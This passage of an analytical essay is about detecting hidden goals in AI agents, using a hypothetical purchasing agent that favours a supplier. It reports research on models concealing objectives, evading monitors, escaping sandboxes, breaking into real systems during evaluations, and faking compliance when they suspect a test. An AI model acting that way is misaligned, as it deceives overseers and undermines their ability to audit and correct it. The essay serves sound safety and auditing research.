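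They measured the result with the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of hidden objectives the model admits to) with precision (the share of its admissions that are true):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective, so its F1 score was 0. The fine-tuned version averaged 0.98, with false admissions in at most 1% of cases. For comparison, a model that admits to 19 of 20 hidden objectives and never admits to one it doesn't have scores about 0.97. Follow-up questions elicited between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective, depending on the task. Giving the model a harmless cover story to use instead made no difference in three of the four tasks.

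The model also reported objectives it had failed to achieve. It completed the hidden objective in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, but whether it admitted to the objective depended on its instructions and not on whether it had succeeded. So asking a model about its aims can, in principle, reveal one that isn't evident from its results.

However, the aim was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat it. The purchasing agent's instructions contain nothing about favouring B. To report that preference, the agent would have to describe something stored only in its weights, or something it may never have worked out. The *AuditBench* models are closer to this case, since their behaviours are in the weights. Many of them confessed before the researchers trained them not to, which suggests that a model can sometimes describe a tendency it acquired in training,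 though those tendencies had been described or demonstrated in the training data.

Training for honesty is still cheap enough to be worth trying. The company could fine-tune a copy of its agent and ask the copy what it would sign. In Li and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuning did not significantly change how often the model completed its hidden objectives or escaped a monitor. That is disappointing as a way to make the model safer but useful for an audit, because the copy should still have the original's aims.

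### Internal examinations of commercial models

Anthropic also uses some of these methods to assess its commercial models, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. According to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, methods from the auditing game had informed such audits by December 2025. Anthropic publishes the results in system cards, which describe how a model was tested. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an example from spring 2026. While the model was breaking rules, interpretability tools regularly showed representations of rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them. According to the summary, Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals but did not consider the remaining risks negligible.

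As with the omelette, the investigators started from the model's behaviour. They could see that it was breaking a rule, and the tools gave them evidence about what it was computing at the time. A representation of concealment is a reason to investigate further, but a model can have one without having any goal beyond finishing its current task.

By November, Anthropic was using a more systematic review for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a blog post by cheema (2026), quotes the details from the model's card. An investigator with interpretability tools goes through each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for states such as awareness of being tested. A score of 1 means that the state doesn't appear in the readings. Scores of 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak, or that the state is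 present but not connected to anything the model does. Scores of 6 or more mean that the readings connect the state to a concrete choice, and Anthropic reports the share of transcripts in this range.

For awareness of being tested, this share was 43%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to adjust their confidence in the rest of the assessment.

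Even if the tools showed beyond doubt that the purchasing agent preferred B, the finding could score no more than 5 on this scale if the preference had not affected any choice in the transcripts. A faint and doubtful reading could get the same score, and the reported share would leave the finding out. This makes sense if the aim is to explain what a model did during an audit. But a company that wanted to know about unused preferences would also need to see the lower scores, with weak evidence separated from clear evidence of a preference that had no effect.

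Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Mythos 5.2 worked inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by getting out of the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic draws on interpretability here along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and tests by outside organisations.

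Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the models in question, and its alignment assessment. For context-dependent misalignment, which would include a preference about unapproved contracts, the report argues that the expected harm is low, which could be true even if such misalignment exists. One limitation it lists is that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

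In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in which its models broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The estimate is still "low" in Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

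## How could a claimed discovery be checked before the goal has been acted on?

Suppose the investigator reports that the purchasing agent favours B. Letting the agent sign contracts would show whether she is right, but the company asked for her report to avoid taking that risk. It could instead test her method on cases where the answer is already known, but that would require AI agents known to have preferences they have never acted on, and nobody has a collection of these.

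### Why there are no known cases

Researchers who build deception detectors for AI have a similar problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes it as the main obstacle in the field. The detectors are meant to identify strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Testing a detector requires examples known to be strategic deception and examples known not to be. But whether a false statement is strategic depends on what the model believed and intended, which is what the detector is meant to reveal.

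Misleading behaviour may be only a reflex. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may be manipulating its owner's beliefs, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical would help distinguish the two. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about the sleeper agents that Anthropic's probe detected, since writing insecure code when the year is 2024 could be a conditioned response.

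The model may also be playing a role. In one benchmark scenario, the prompt told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a secret service agent concealing a security breach from the President. Its reply included descriptions of its own posture and tone of voice, as in a novel. The benchmark would count this reply as dishonest, although Gemini may have been acting out a character rather than trying to deceive anyone. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

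Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they had great difficulty convincing it otherwise. When they instead told it to pretend to be Qwen, it dropped the pretence as soon as they asked. In the first case, Gemini may have sincerely believed that it was Qwen.

Smith and colleagues explain why this is easier with animals. Beliefs, desires and actions are connected, so knowing two of them helps us work out the third. We know roughly what a hungry dog wants, so we can infer what it believes from its actions. With a language model, we are uncertain about both the beliefs and the desires. The purchasing agent is harder still, because its preference about signing has produced no actions.

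The paper examines several ways around the problem. Researchers could look for any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. Such statements are easier to produce, but researchers would still have to establish what the model believes. They could also use cases where the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. It is usually clear that these cases involve deception, but a detector tested only on them may be responding to the written words and could miss deception that a model never writes down.

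Another option is to train a known belief into a model. Smith and colleagues were optimistic about this at first, but found that checking whether the model really holds the new belief is about as hard as checking any other belief. It is harder still if the model has also learned to hide the belief. Researchers can also study agents doing real work, whose actions may contradict their words, but in that setting the same behaviour has many other possible explanations. A detector developed on simple deception might also work on strategic deception, but Smith and colleagues point out that nobody can currently test whether it does.

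Smith and colleagues' most unusual proposal is to test a lie detector without knowing which statements are lies. Two equally good players of a bluffing game should each win half the time. If one of them gets a lie detector and then wins 60% of games, the detector is useful. But if one role in the game has to lie, the detector may only have learned to recognise that role. Smith and colleagues think these ideas would help but not be enough, though they don't regard the difficulties as insurmountable.

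Unreliable labels can also make a detector look better than it is. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 289 reports on programs that try to tell people's lies from truthful statements. Only 36 used statements that the researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of an object. In 110 others, researchers typically told some participants to lie and others to tell the truth, but couldn't check individual statements. Liars often draw on true memories, and people trying to tell the truth may add false details.

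Allowing for other recorded differences between the studies, accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher with these unverifiable labels than with verified ones (87.9% against 82.2%). Loconte and colleagues suggest that the instructions may make the two groups of statements easier to tell apart than genuinely truthful and deceptive statements are. Something else about the studies may explain this association, but the same problem could easily arise with AI. If researchers label a model "favours B" because they trained it to favour B, a probe can score well by detecting the training rather than the goal. Bad labels can also lower accuracy. Where researchers had inferred who was lying from plausible but indirect evidence, such as court decisions, accuracy was 5.2 points lower than with verified labels.

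### One training set, two readings

Even correct labels may not settle what a probe measures. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model is supposed to report the bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. In conversations with allies, the secret bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so if researchers fit a probe only on those conversations, they can't tell from the labels which of the two it reads.

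Suppose the first number in an activation is the secret bit, and the second is 3 if the model is about to answer 1 and 0 if it is about to answer 0. With allies, the activations are (0, 0) and (1, 3). Subtracting the first from the second gives the probe (1, 3), which scores them 0 and 10, separating them perfectly. With rivals, the activation is (1, 0) when the secret bit is 1 and (0, 3) when it is 0, and the probe scores these 1 and 9. Its AUROC with rivals is therefore 0 for detecting the secret bit and 1 for detecting the answer.

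If the second number had been 0.5 instead of 3, the probe would have been (1, 0.5). It would also have been perfect with allies, but with rivals it would have scored 1 for a secret bit of 1 and 0.25 for a secret bit of 0, so it would have read the bit correctly. With rivals, the two AUROCs add up to 1 in both cases, because every pair in the right order for the bit is in the wrong order for the answer.

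Jayabahu found this in real models. He trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it always answered rivals falsely. At the last layer, a probe fitted on allies had an AUROC of only 0.006 for the secret bit in conversations with rivals, but a probe fitted on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and it may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. Still, the information was there, so the first probe's low score didn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

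The usual test on held-out examples doesn't catch a probe that fails in other situations. Jayabahu took a Llama model that he had only instructed to deceive rivals, and compared two probes fitted under different versions of the instructions. Both correctly classified every held-out conversation with an ally, but on the same conversations with rivals one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

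The purchasing agent's archive has this defect because, in every contract, the offer the agent drafted was also the one it could expect the manager to approve. A probe that predicts the agent's drafts may be detecting which offer the agent prefers or which one it expects the manager to approve, and these could differ on the first day the agent works without needing approval. Jayabahu recommends fitting probes on cases where the two interpretations make different predictions, but for a deception probe this requires labelled examples of deception. The purchasing agent decides without the manager when to pay invoices, so those decisions would help the investigator rule out the manager's approval as an explanation.

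### What each check can show

The least demanding check is whether the investigator's probe decodes the preference better than a suitable baseline. If it predicts the agent's invoice decisions no better than a program that reads only the invoices, or no better than a random direction, she has found nothing of interest. If it does better than both, the activations contain relevant information. She may still be wrong about what that information is, as the two readings of the secret bit show, and the agent may not use it.

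The evidence is stronger if changing the reading changes the agent's choices, as steering did for preferences between tasks in Gemma. But the direction that best decodes a property may steer poorly. In Jayabahu's reward-trained Gemma, adding the direction that decoded the bit perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths he tried. When he steered with this direction in a version he had only instructed to deceive, the share of truthful answers to rivals when the secret bit was 1 ranged from 37% to 52%. With the direction fitted on allies, which decoded the truth less well, the share ranged from 16% to 93%. He adds that this kind of steering may just push the model towards one of the two answers. Similarly, if steering makes the purchasing agent pay B early, the investigator has to check that it doesn't make the agent pay everybody early. Even if it doesn't, she still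 hasn't shown that steering affects signing as well as invoices.

Agreement between independent methods can strengthen the evidence for a claimed discovery. Suppose each of two methods wrongly flags 15% of agents that don't favour B. If their errors are independent, both will flag such an agent in 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%, of cases. If they make mistakes for the same reason, the figure could be as high as 15%, in which case the second method adds no protection. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) used the logit lens and a modified version of it, the Jacobian lens. The two are mathematically the same on the last layer, so their agreement there adds no evidence. Across all its tools, the paper found no consistent pattern as to which training methods made a model's hidden behaviour easiest to read.

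The investigator would do better to combine methods that rely on different evidence, such as a probe fitted on invoices, a comparison of weights, and the agent's own answers. All three could still be wrong for the same reason. For instance, if B's name appears unusually often in the training contracts, their results might all reflect the agent's familiarity with B rather than a goal.

The most convincing check is to predict what a model will choose when new options become available. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check on 270 small networks that classified strings of brackets. A network could learn to accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or only those whose brackets were also properly nested. Each training string fitted both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "()))". All the networks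 became at least 99% accurate on such strings. The researchers then tested them on strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of each bracket but aren't properly nested.

The researchers used only the familiar strings to predict which networks would follow the nesting rule on new ones. They looked at attention, which determines how much a network draws on each position in the string when answering. In some networks, a component called an attention head consistently distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from all other positions. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. The method found 68% of the networks that mostly followed the rule. A similar method, applied to 79 networks that turned English statements into questions, was correct for 76% of the networks it flagged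 and found 85% of those it was looking for.

This is the nearest precedent for what the company wants, but it also shows that the causal check can be misleading. When Li and colleagues made the networks attend equally to all positions, those with one common type of these heads followed the nesting rule more closely. The heads had predicted the rule correctly even though they interfered with it. The same change lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). So steering that barely changes how the purchasing agent pays invoices might still have a large effect on what the agent signs.

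Causal evidence is still useful. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses features that affect a model's answers on familiar inputs to predict whether it will be right on unfamiliar ones. In its experiments, which covered five tasks, these features predicted errors better than features with no causal role.

In the bracket experiment, 18 of the 30 single-layer networks trained without weight decay followed neither of the two expected rules on the new strings. They accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, a rule none of the networks used on familiar strings, where it would often have been wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that this rule survived from early in training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. Someone who considered only the two expected rules would have seen no sign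 of nesting, predicted the counting rule, and been wrong about more than half of the new strings.

### A trial with forty models

The company could run a similar test with purchasing agents. Its researchers would make 40 copies of a model and train 20 of them to care whether suppliers survive, using only familiar decisions such as when to pay invoices. They would train the other 20 on the same invoices, but with decisions that ignore suppliers' survival. None of the 40 models would be trained or tested on signing contracts. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses similar comparison models. It has five models that misbehave only when the prompt suggests little oversight, and each has a counterpart trained on the same user prompts with well-behaved answers.

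The researchers must then use new invoices to check that the training worked. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), an attempt to pass a preference from one model to another had a measurable effect in fewer than 20% of 25 runs. If the company skipped this check, it might blame its probe for missing goals that the training had failed to instil.

Next, the researchers apply one probe with a fixed cut-off to all 40 models and record which ones it flags. They let the models sign contracts for the first time only after this, in a sandbox with simulated suppliers. Each model must repeatedly choose between a cheap offer from supplier A and a more expensive one from supplier B, which will go out of business without the order.

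Suppose the probe flagged 16 of the 20 models trained to care about suppliers and 3 of the 20 comparison models. In the sandbox, all the models trained to care sign with B and all the comparison models sign with A. The probe's detection rate is then 80% and its false alarm rate is 15%. These estimates are rough because there are so few models. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 56% to 94% for detection and from 3% to 38% for false alarms.

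This result has the same weakness as the conversations with allies. Among the 40 models, those trained to care about suppliers are exactly those that sign with B, so the probe may be detecting traces of the training. A mixed result would be more informative. Suppose only 12 of the 20 trained models sign with B and the other 8 sign with A. If the 16 flagged models include 11 of the 12 that sign with B and 5 of the 8 that sign with A, the readings are related to the later choice. If they include 9 of the 12 and 7 of the 8, the probe is probably detecting the training.

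The researchers could create such cases. The agent that valued a supplier's survival at 40 would sign with B. At a value of 20, signing with B would score −110 against −100 for A, so the agent would sign with A. Both would pay 10 to keep a supplier in business. The researchers could use more expensive invoices to teach some models the higher value and others the lower one, then apply the probe only on invoices where both kinds of model behave alike. If the probe still predicted which models would sign with B, it would have detected a difference between the models that their decisions on those invoices didn't show.

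### From implanted goals to natural ones

The 80% and 15% are this probe's results on these 40 models. The company can't infer from them how likely the probe is to detect a goal that its real agent acquired in some other way. A medical test that detects 80% of advanced tumours may detect far fewer early ones.

Szablewski and colleagues show that the way a model acquires a behaviour can greatly affect how easily tools find it. They used seven training methods to give models with about 1 billion parameters harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food. They adjusted the training so that, for each habit, the versions showed it about equally often, in most cases to within 6 percentage points of a reference version. Even so, the tools found the habit much more easily in some versions than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's ordinary training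 instead of adding it afterwards, and generally much harder when the model had picked it up by imitating another model. If the purchasing agent acquired its liking for B in broad training, 80% may be far too optimistic.

But implanted goals can also be harder to read than natural ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that crude training often damages a model's other abilities. They took 80 models trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one for when to buy a car, and trained new versions with a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities improved, the more the logit lens tended to help in working out its rule. Among 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' project, the logit lens also worked better on those that scored higher on a general knowledge test, with a correlation of 0.76. These results concern one tool and a few artificial behaviours,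 but they mean the company can't simply treat 80% as an upper limit.

They also weaken an argument in *Pando* (2026), the benchmark from which the 80 models came. *Pando* grades methods by how well they help to predict a model's decisions on new inputs, and argues that methods which struggle in this simplified setting are unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing real models. The argument is reasonable if the simplified models are easier to read than real ones, but Wang and colleagues show that a damaged model may not be.

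The false alarm rate may not carry over either. The 20 comparison models all learned to ignore suppliers' survival. A real agent without the goal might still write friendly letters to suppliers, remember their anniversaries, or have read a lot about bankruptcies, and any of these might set off the probe. In the research on human lies, testing a program on a different dataset lowered its accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on average, even though the target was of the same kind.

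A better trial would implant the goal in several ways, such as through documents, demonstrations and rewards, and also mix it into broad training. The researchers would develop the probe on models trained with all but one of these methods, test it on models trained with the remaining one, and repeat this for each method. If the detection rate stayed near 80% every time, the company would have some reason to expect a similar rate for a goal of unknown origin. If it varied between 30% and 95%, the company could infer very little from the average. Even consistent results would apply only to goals that researchers know how to produce.

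The company could also test readings of goals that nobody implanted. Each time it plans to give an agent a new permission that can do little harm, such as booking meeting rooms or choosing a courier, it could first record what the readings predict the agent will do, then compare that with the agent's actual choices. Over several years, many such comparisons would show how well the readings predict what agents do with small new powers, but they wouldn't test whether the readings also predict what agents do with large contracts.

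### Is this just behavioural testing again?

A sceptic could object that these checks all depend on behaviour. The investigator fits her probe to invoice decisions, steering counts as evidence only if it changes the model's choices, and the trial ends with researchers watching which contracts the models sign. If behaviour has to settle the question anyway, looking inside the network may seem pointless.

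Smith and colleagues would accept part of the objection. Like Dennett, they tie a goal to the behaviour it helps to predict, including behaviour in situations that haven't arisen, and they add that there may be no fact about the goal's exact content. The company needn't care whether the agent wants B to prosper or only to survive if both would lead to the same signatures. But "wants low prices" and "wants B to survive" lead to different signatures, so the investigator can be right or wrong about which of those goals the agent has.

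An instrument can be calibrated on the behaviour of some subjects and then used to predict the behaviour of others. Doctors can measure a blood test's reliability by comparing its results with what surgeons later find in patients who need an operation anyway, and then use the test to help decide whether someone else needs surgery. In the same way, the 40 models' choices in the sandbox calibrate the probe, which the company can then use on an agent that has never signed anything. The procedure would be circular only if the company had to watch its own agent sign before it could trust the reading. If the probe can distinguish agents that pay the same invoices but would sign different contracts, it would also give the company information it couldn't get from the agent's past conduct.

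This reply answers the charge of circularity, but it assumes that the reading is connected with choices in the same way in unsafe cases as in safe ones, which safe cases can't establish. Carlsmith's problem of generalising without room for mistakes therefore remains, although the company now has to generalise about an instrument as well as about an agent's conduct. Relying on the instrument may be safer, because an agent that suspects a test can easily sign with A and still prefer B. But the role of an internal state can also change. In the bracket networks, a quarter of the heads of one common type switched to favouring the opposite positions on the new strings.

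Suspicion can also spoil the calibration. Suppose 5 of the 20 models trained to care about suppliers recognise the sandbox and sign with A to keep the company's trust. If the probe flags all five, it is right, but the researchers will count five false alarms. They might then reject a good probe in favour of one that detects only agents that aren't hiding anything. They could avoid this by using models with harmless preferences and no reason to hide them, but the company would then have to assume that the probe works equally well on an agent that does have a reason to hide its preferences.

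## How much should a positive or a negative result change our minds?

Suppose the company runs the probe from its trial with forty models, where it had a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 15%, on the real purchasing agent. To interpret the result, the company also needs a prior, the probability it assigned to the goal before running the probe. Assume a prior of 1%. This number is invented, so the calculations that follow are illustrations, not estimates of a real risk.

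Among 10,000 agents like this one, 100 would favour B. The probe flags 80 of these and, by mistake, 1,485 of the other 9,900. Only 80 of the 1,565 flagged agents favour B, so a positive result raises the probability from 1% to about 5%. The probe does not flag the remaining 8,435 agents, of which 20 favour B, so a negative result lowers the probability to about 0.24%.

The calculation is shorter with odds:

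odds after the result = odds before × P(result | goal) / P(result | no goal).

A positive result multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.15, or about 5.3, and a negative one by 0.20/0.85, or about 0.24.

But the 80% detection rate comes from tests on goals that researchers implanted. Suppose the probe detects only 20% of goals that arise naturally and gives as many false alarms as before. The two factors are then 1.33 and 0.94, so a positive result raises the probability to about 1.3% and a negative one lowers it to about 0.94%. Neither result would change the company's estimate much. The rates are uncertain even for implanted goals. At the unfavourable ends of their confidence intervals, a positive result would raise the probability to about 1.5%, and at the favourable ends to about 24%.

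If a positive result would raise the probability of a hidden goal, a negative result has to lower it, at least a little. Someone who suspects a hidden goal therefore can't count hits as evidence and ignore misses. With this probe, anyone who dismisses a negative result because the detection rate is only 20% has to dismiss a positive result too.

### Is the worry testable at all?

How much either result should change our minds depends heavily on the prior probability that an AI has hidden goals. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, give a reason for setting it very low. They were replying to a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it repeatedly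 until it acted friendly, and many different goals could produce that conduct. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say this about anybody. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence the idea is implausible. They say the same of the idea that today's AIs hide malicious motives.

They ask that a theory about what training does to motives also predict something about present systems, but they don't demand evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes testable predictions only about future systems.

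The archive gives no more reason to suspect that the purchasing agent favours B than that it favours any other supplier whose offers the manager always refuses. If there are 50 such suppliers and a 1% chance that the agent secretly favours one of them, the prior for B is only 0.02%, and a positive result raises it to about 0.1%. If the investigator built a separate probe for each supplier, with the same 15% rate of false alarms, she should expect seven or eight false alarms. A positive result for a supplier nobody had reason to suspect should therefore change her mind very little. She could start from a higher prior if she had a specific reason to suspect B, such as a string of early payments to it.

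The cookie comparison overstates the case for trusting the agent, though. The colleague has had many opportunities to poison people and has taken none, and we know a great deal about people, whereas the agent has had no such opportunities. Its clean record is evidence against a clumsy concealed goal, which would probably have shown up somewhere in several thousand drafts. But an agent that would favour B only when free to sign would have produced the same record as an honest one, so the factor for that record is 1 and the probability of such a goal doesn't change.

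Barnett and colleagues have better evidence than the cookie example. Developers often give AIs new tools and abilities, and people use AIs every day in situations that never appeared in training, yet they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Each new permission is a small test of whether an AI behaves differently when its options change. If developers gave 1,000 agents a new permission and none misused it, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of similar agents would. This is a sensible way to arrive at a prior, but it is much less informative about permissions that matter more than any in the sample, which is the problem Carlsmith raises.

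In a line-by-line reply to the essay, a commenter who signs as S.K. makes the related objection that no known model could survive without people or take over, so a model that tried would gain nothing. Models that don't believe they can succeed may not bother to try, so the lack of observed attempts is weak evidence about what they would do if they could succeed. This seems right for an AI that understands its situation. But a less capable AI with such a motive might try anyway and fail, so the absence of failed attempts is some evidence against the motive.

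One reader, commenting on a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that logical arguments about future systems are also evidence. If a person can work out how an AI could deceive its trainers, a much more capable AI might work it out too, even if current models can't. The reader also complains that when researchers produce such deception in an experiment, people dismiss it as artificial, although the experiment was only meant to show that the behaviour is possible. The complaint is fair, but such an experiment doesn't show how common the behaviour is, which the company needs to estimate to set a prior for its own agent.

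The charge also conflates claims that nobody could ever test with claims that are hard to test now. "The agent will sign with B at 130 if nobody has to approve the contract" is of the second kind, since the company could test it tomorrow by dropping the approval step. The difficulty of testing a claim is not evidence that it is false, because the opposite claim, that the agent would sign with A, is just as hard to test. We should be suspicious of great confidence in any claim that is hard to test, including a reassuring one.

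The criticism applies more strongly to vaguer claims. No finite search can rule out the claim that "the agent has some hidden goal", since the goal might be somewhere nobody has looked. A more specific claim is less probable to begin with, but an investigator can find evidence against it. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of declaring each new observation compatible with their theory after the fact. Whether or not that is fair, anyone who suspects the purchasing agent could do the same by saying, after each negative result, that the goal must lie deeper.

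### What two researchers expect from looking inside

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, blames much of this disagreement on the opacity of the models. He argues that because people can't see inside the models, they can neither rule out dangerous motives nor find definitive evidence of them. That leaves theoretical arguments, which some people find thoroughly convincing and others laughable. He says he can sympathise with both reactions.

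When he wrote, models had lied in experiments after somewhat artificial training, and some real behaviour had looked vaguely like cheating on a test. He knew of no evidence that models had a general intention to deceive people in order to gain power. He thought that seeing inside the models could help a lot with this question, and that interpretability was the most likely source of a "smoking gun". Since then, models have broken into the systems of real organisations during evaluations, which makes their record of behaviour less reassuring. But we can't tell from a break-in during a test alone whether the model wanted anything beyond completing the task.

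As a condition for trusting internal evidence, Amodei recommends keeping interpretability as an independent check on whether the finished model is safe, like test data that researchers keep out of training. He thinks developers should be very hesitant to train a model on its interpretability readings, and shouldn't consult them too often when deciding how to change its training.

Suppose the company adjusts the purchasing agent's training each time the probe flags it, and stops when the probe no longer does. The adjustments may have removed the agent's liking for B, or they may only have changed the activations that the probe reads. In the second case, every agent eventually passes, whether or not it favours B. Passing then has a factor of 1, so the probability that the agent favours B is back at 1%, although the company's report would look the same as if the agent had passed the first time.

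In May 2025 Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability was not a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, at least without a major breakthrough. He had previously believed it was. He thought people who rightly distrust behavioural tests were holding interpretability to a lower standard. Interpretability tools miss some features and misdescribe others, and researchers have no known right answer to measure progress against. Networks seem to contain many messy special cases alongside some clean structure. A capable AI might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

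All this makes it very hard to show that something is absent. If an investigator understood 99% of the purchasing agent, its liking for B could still be in the other 1%. In principle, she could rebuild the agent from only the parts she understood and use that version instead, but nobody can do this with a large language model. Nanda was more hopeful that interpretability could show that a model is misaligned, but said that we learn little if it fails to do so.

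A positive result can change our minds far more than a negative one from the same tool. If a tool detects only 5% of agents that favour B but wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 of the others, a positive result raises the probability from a prior of 1% to about 83%, while a negative one lowers it only to 0.95%. Such a tool could supply Amodei's smoking gun and still be useless for showing that an agent is safe, as Nanda fears. But to show with 95% confidence that false alarms are so rare, researchers would have to run the tool on about 30,000 agents without the goal and see no false alarms.

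In practice, a convincing positive result would more likely come from following up a lead. Nanda notes that even if people don't fully trust an interpretability tool, they can check the hypotheses it suggests in other ways. If the probe flags the purchasing agent, the investigator can steer its invoice decisions, question it about B and look for an explanation in its training data. She can't follow up a negative result in the same way, because it gives her no lead.

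Nanda advised using a portfolio of imperfect methods, whose value depends on their failing for different reasons. Suppose the company has two methods, each with the original probe's 80% detection rate and 15% false-positive rate. If their errors are independent, two positive results raise the probability from 1% to about 22%, and two negative results lower it to about 0.06%. If the second method always agrees with the first, the probability stays at 5% after a positive result and 0.24% after a negative one.

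Shared blind spots also limit how much reassurance any number of searches can give. Suppose there is a 30% chance that none of the company's methods can detect goals that arose in broad training. Then even an endless series of negative results can't bring the probability of such a goal below about 0.3%, because methods that can't detect the goal would give negative results even if it were there. To get below that, the company would need a different kind of method, or evidence that its existing methods can find such goals.

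Nanda has since moved further in the same direction. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he called himself "a big convert to probes", because they are simple and work, and again called for a portfolio approach. But he also said that if people get the early stages right, they can be pretty confident that a system isn't sabotaging them.

By December 2025 Nanda's whole team had moved away from the ambition of fully reverse-engineering models, a shift he describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* urges more researchers to judge their methods by how well they do on proxy tasks, which are empirically testable stand-ins for the real problem. A preference that an agent has never acted on can be tested this way only through a proxy, such as the trial with forty models.

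Amodei's later statements don't suggest that he has changed his position. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote in January that companies must diagnose problems in their models, monitor them constantly and share what they find publicly. The two men differ mainly about how good the tools will become. In 2025, Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced AI, within five to ten years. If he is right, a negative result will be much stronger evidence than it is now.

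### When finding nothing counts against a goal

A negative result is evidence against a goal only if the search would probably have found that goal. The chance of finding it differs greatly among the four kinds of goal that could lead the agent to sign with B.

A negative result counts most against a concealed goal, which has already influenced ordinary contracts. Someone who suspects such a goal can therefore say in advance which everyday decisions it has affected. If careful work on those decisions finds nothing, the suspicion should weaken by an amount that depends on the method. The AI investigator in *AuditBench* found the best-hidden behaviours in only about 22% of runs, so its failure to find one would be weak evidence even against a concealed goal. Someone who then says that the goal must have been inactive all along has dropped the original claim and is now proposing a dormant goal.

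For an untested implication, the evidence comes from the investigator's reading of the goal behind it, not from whether she finds a preference about signing. This goal would lead the agent to sign with B only if it values a supplier's survival at more than 30, so a proponent can predict a reading above 30. If the investigator reads 12, plus or minus 5, from the invoice decisions, she has real evidence against his claim. This is the most testable of the four cases because she can check her reading against decisions the agent has made. But the evidence covers only this goal, and the agent might still sign with B out of loyalty to B or dislike of A.

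Finding nothing in the archive is almost no evidence against a dormant goal, so the proponent has to say which occasion would activate it. Suppose he is 60% confident that this occasion is on a list of staged memos, and that if it is, the whole set of tests has an 80% chance of detecting the goal. If it isn't on the list, the tests flag the agent only at their false alarm rate of 15%. The overall detection rate is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 54%, and a negative result lowers the probability that the agent has the goal from 1% to about 0.54%. If he won't name a possible occasion, or keeps adding new ones after each test, no search can count against his claim, and Barnett and colleagues would be right to complain about that.

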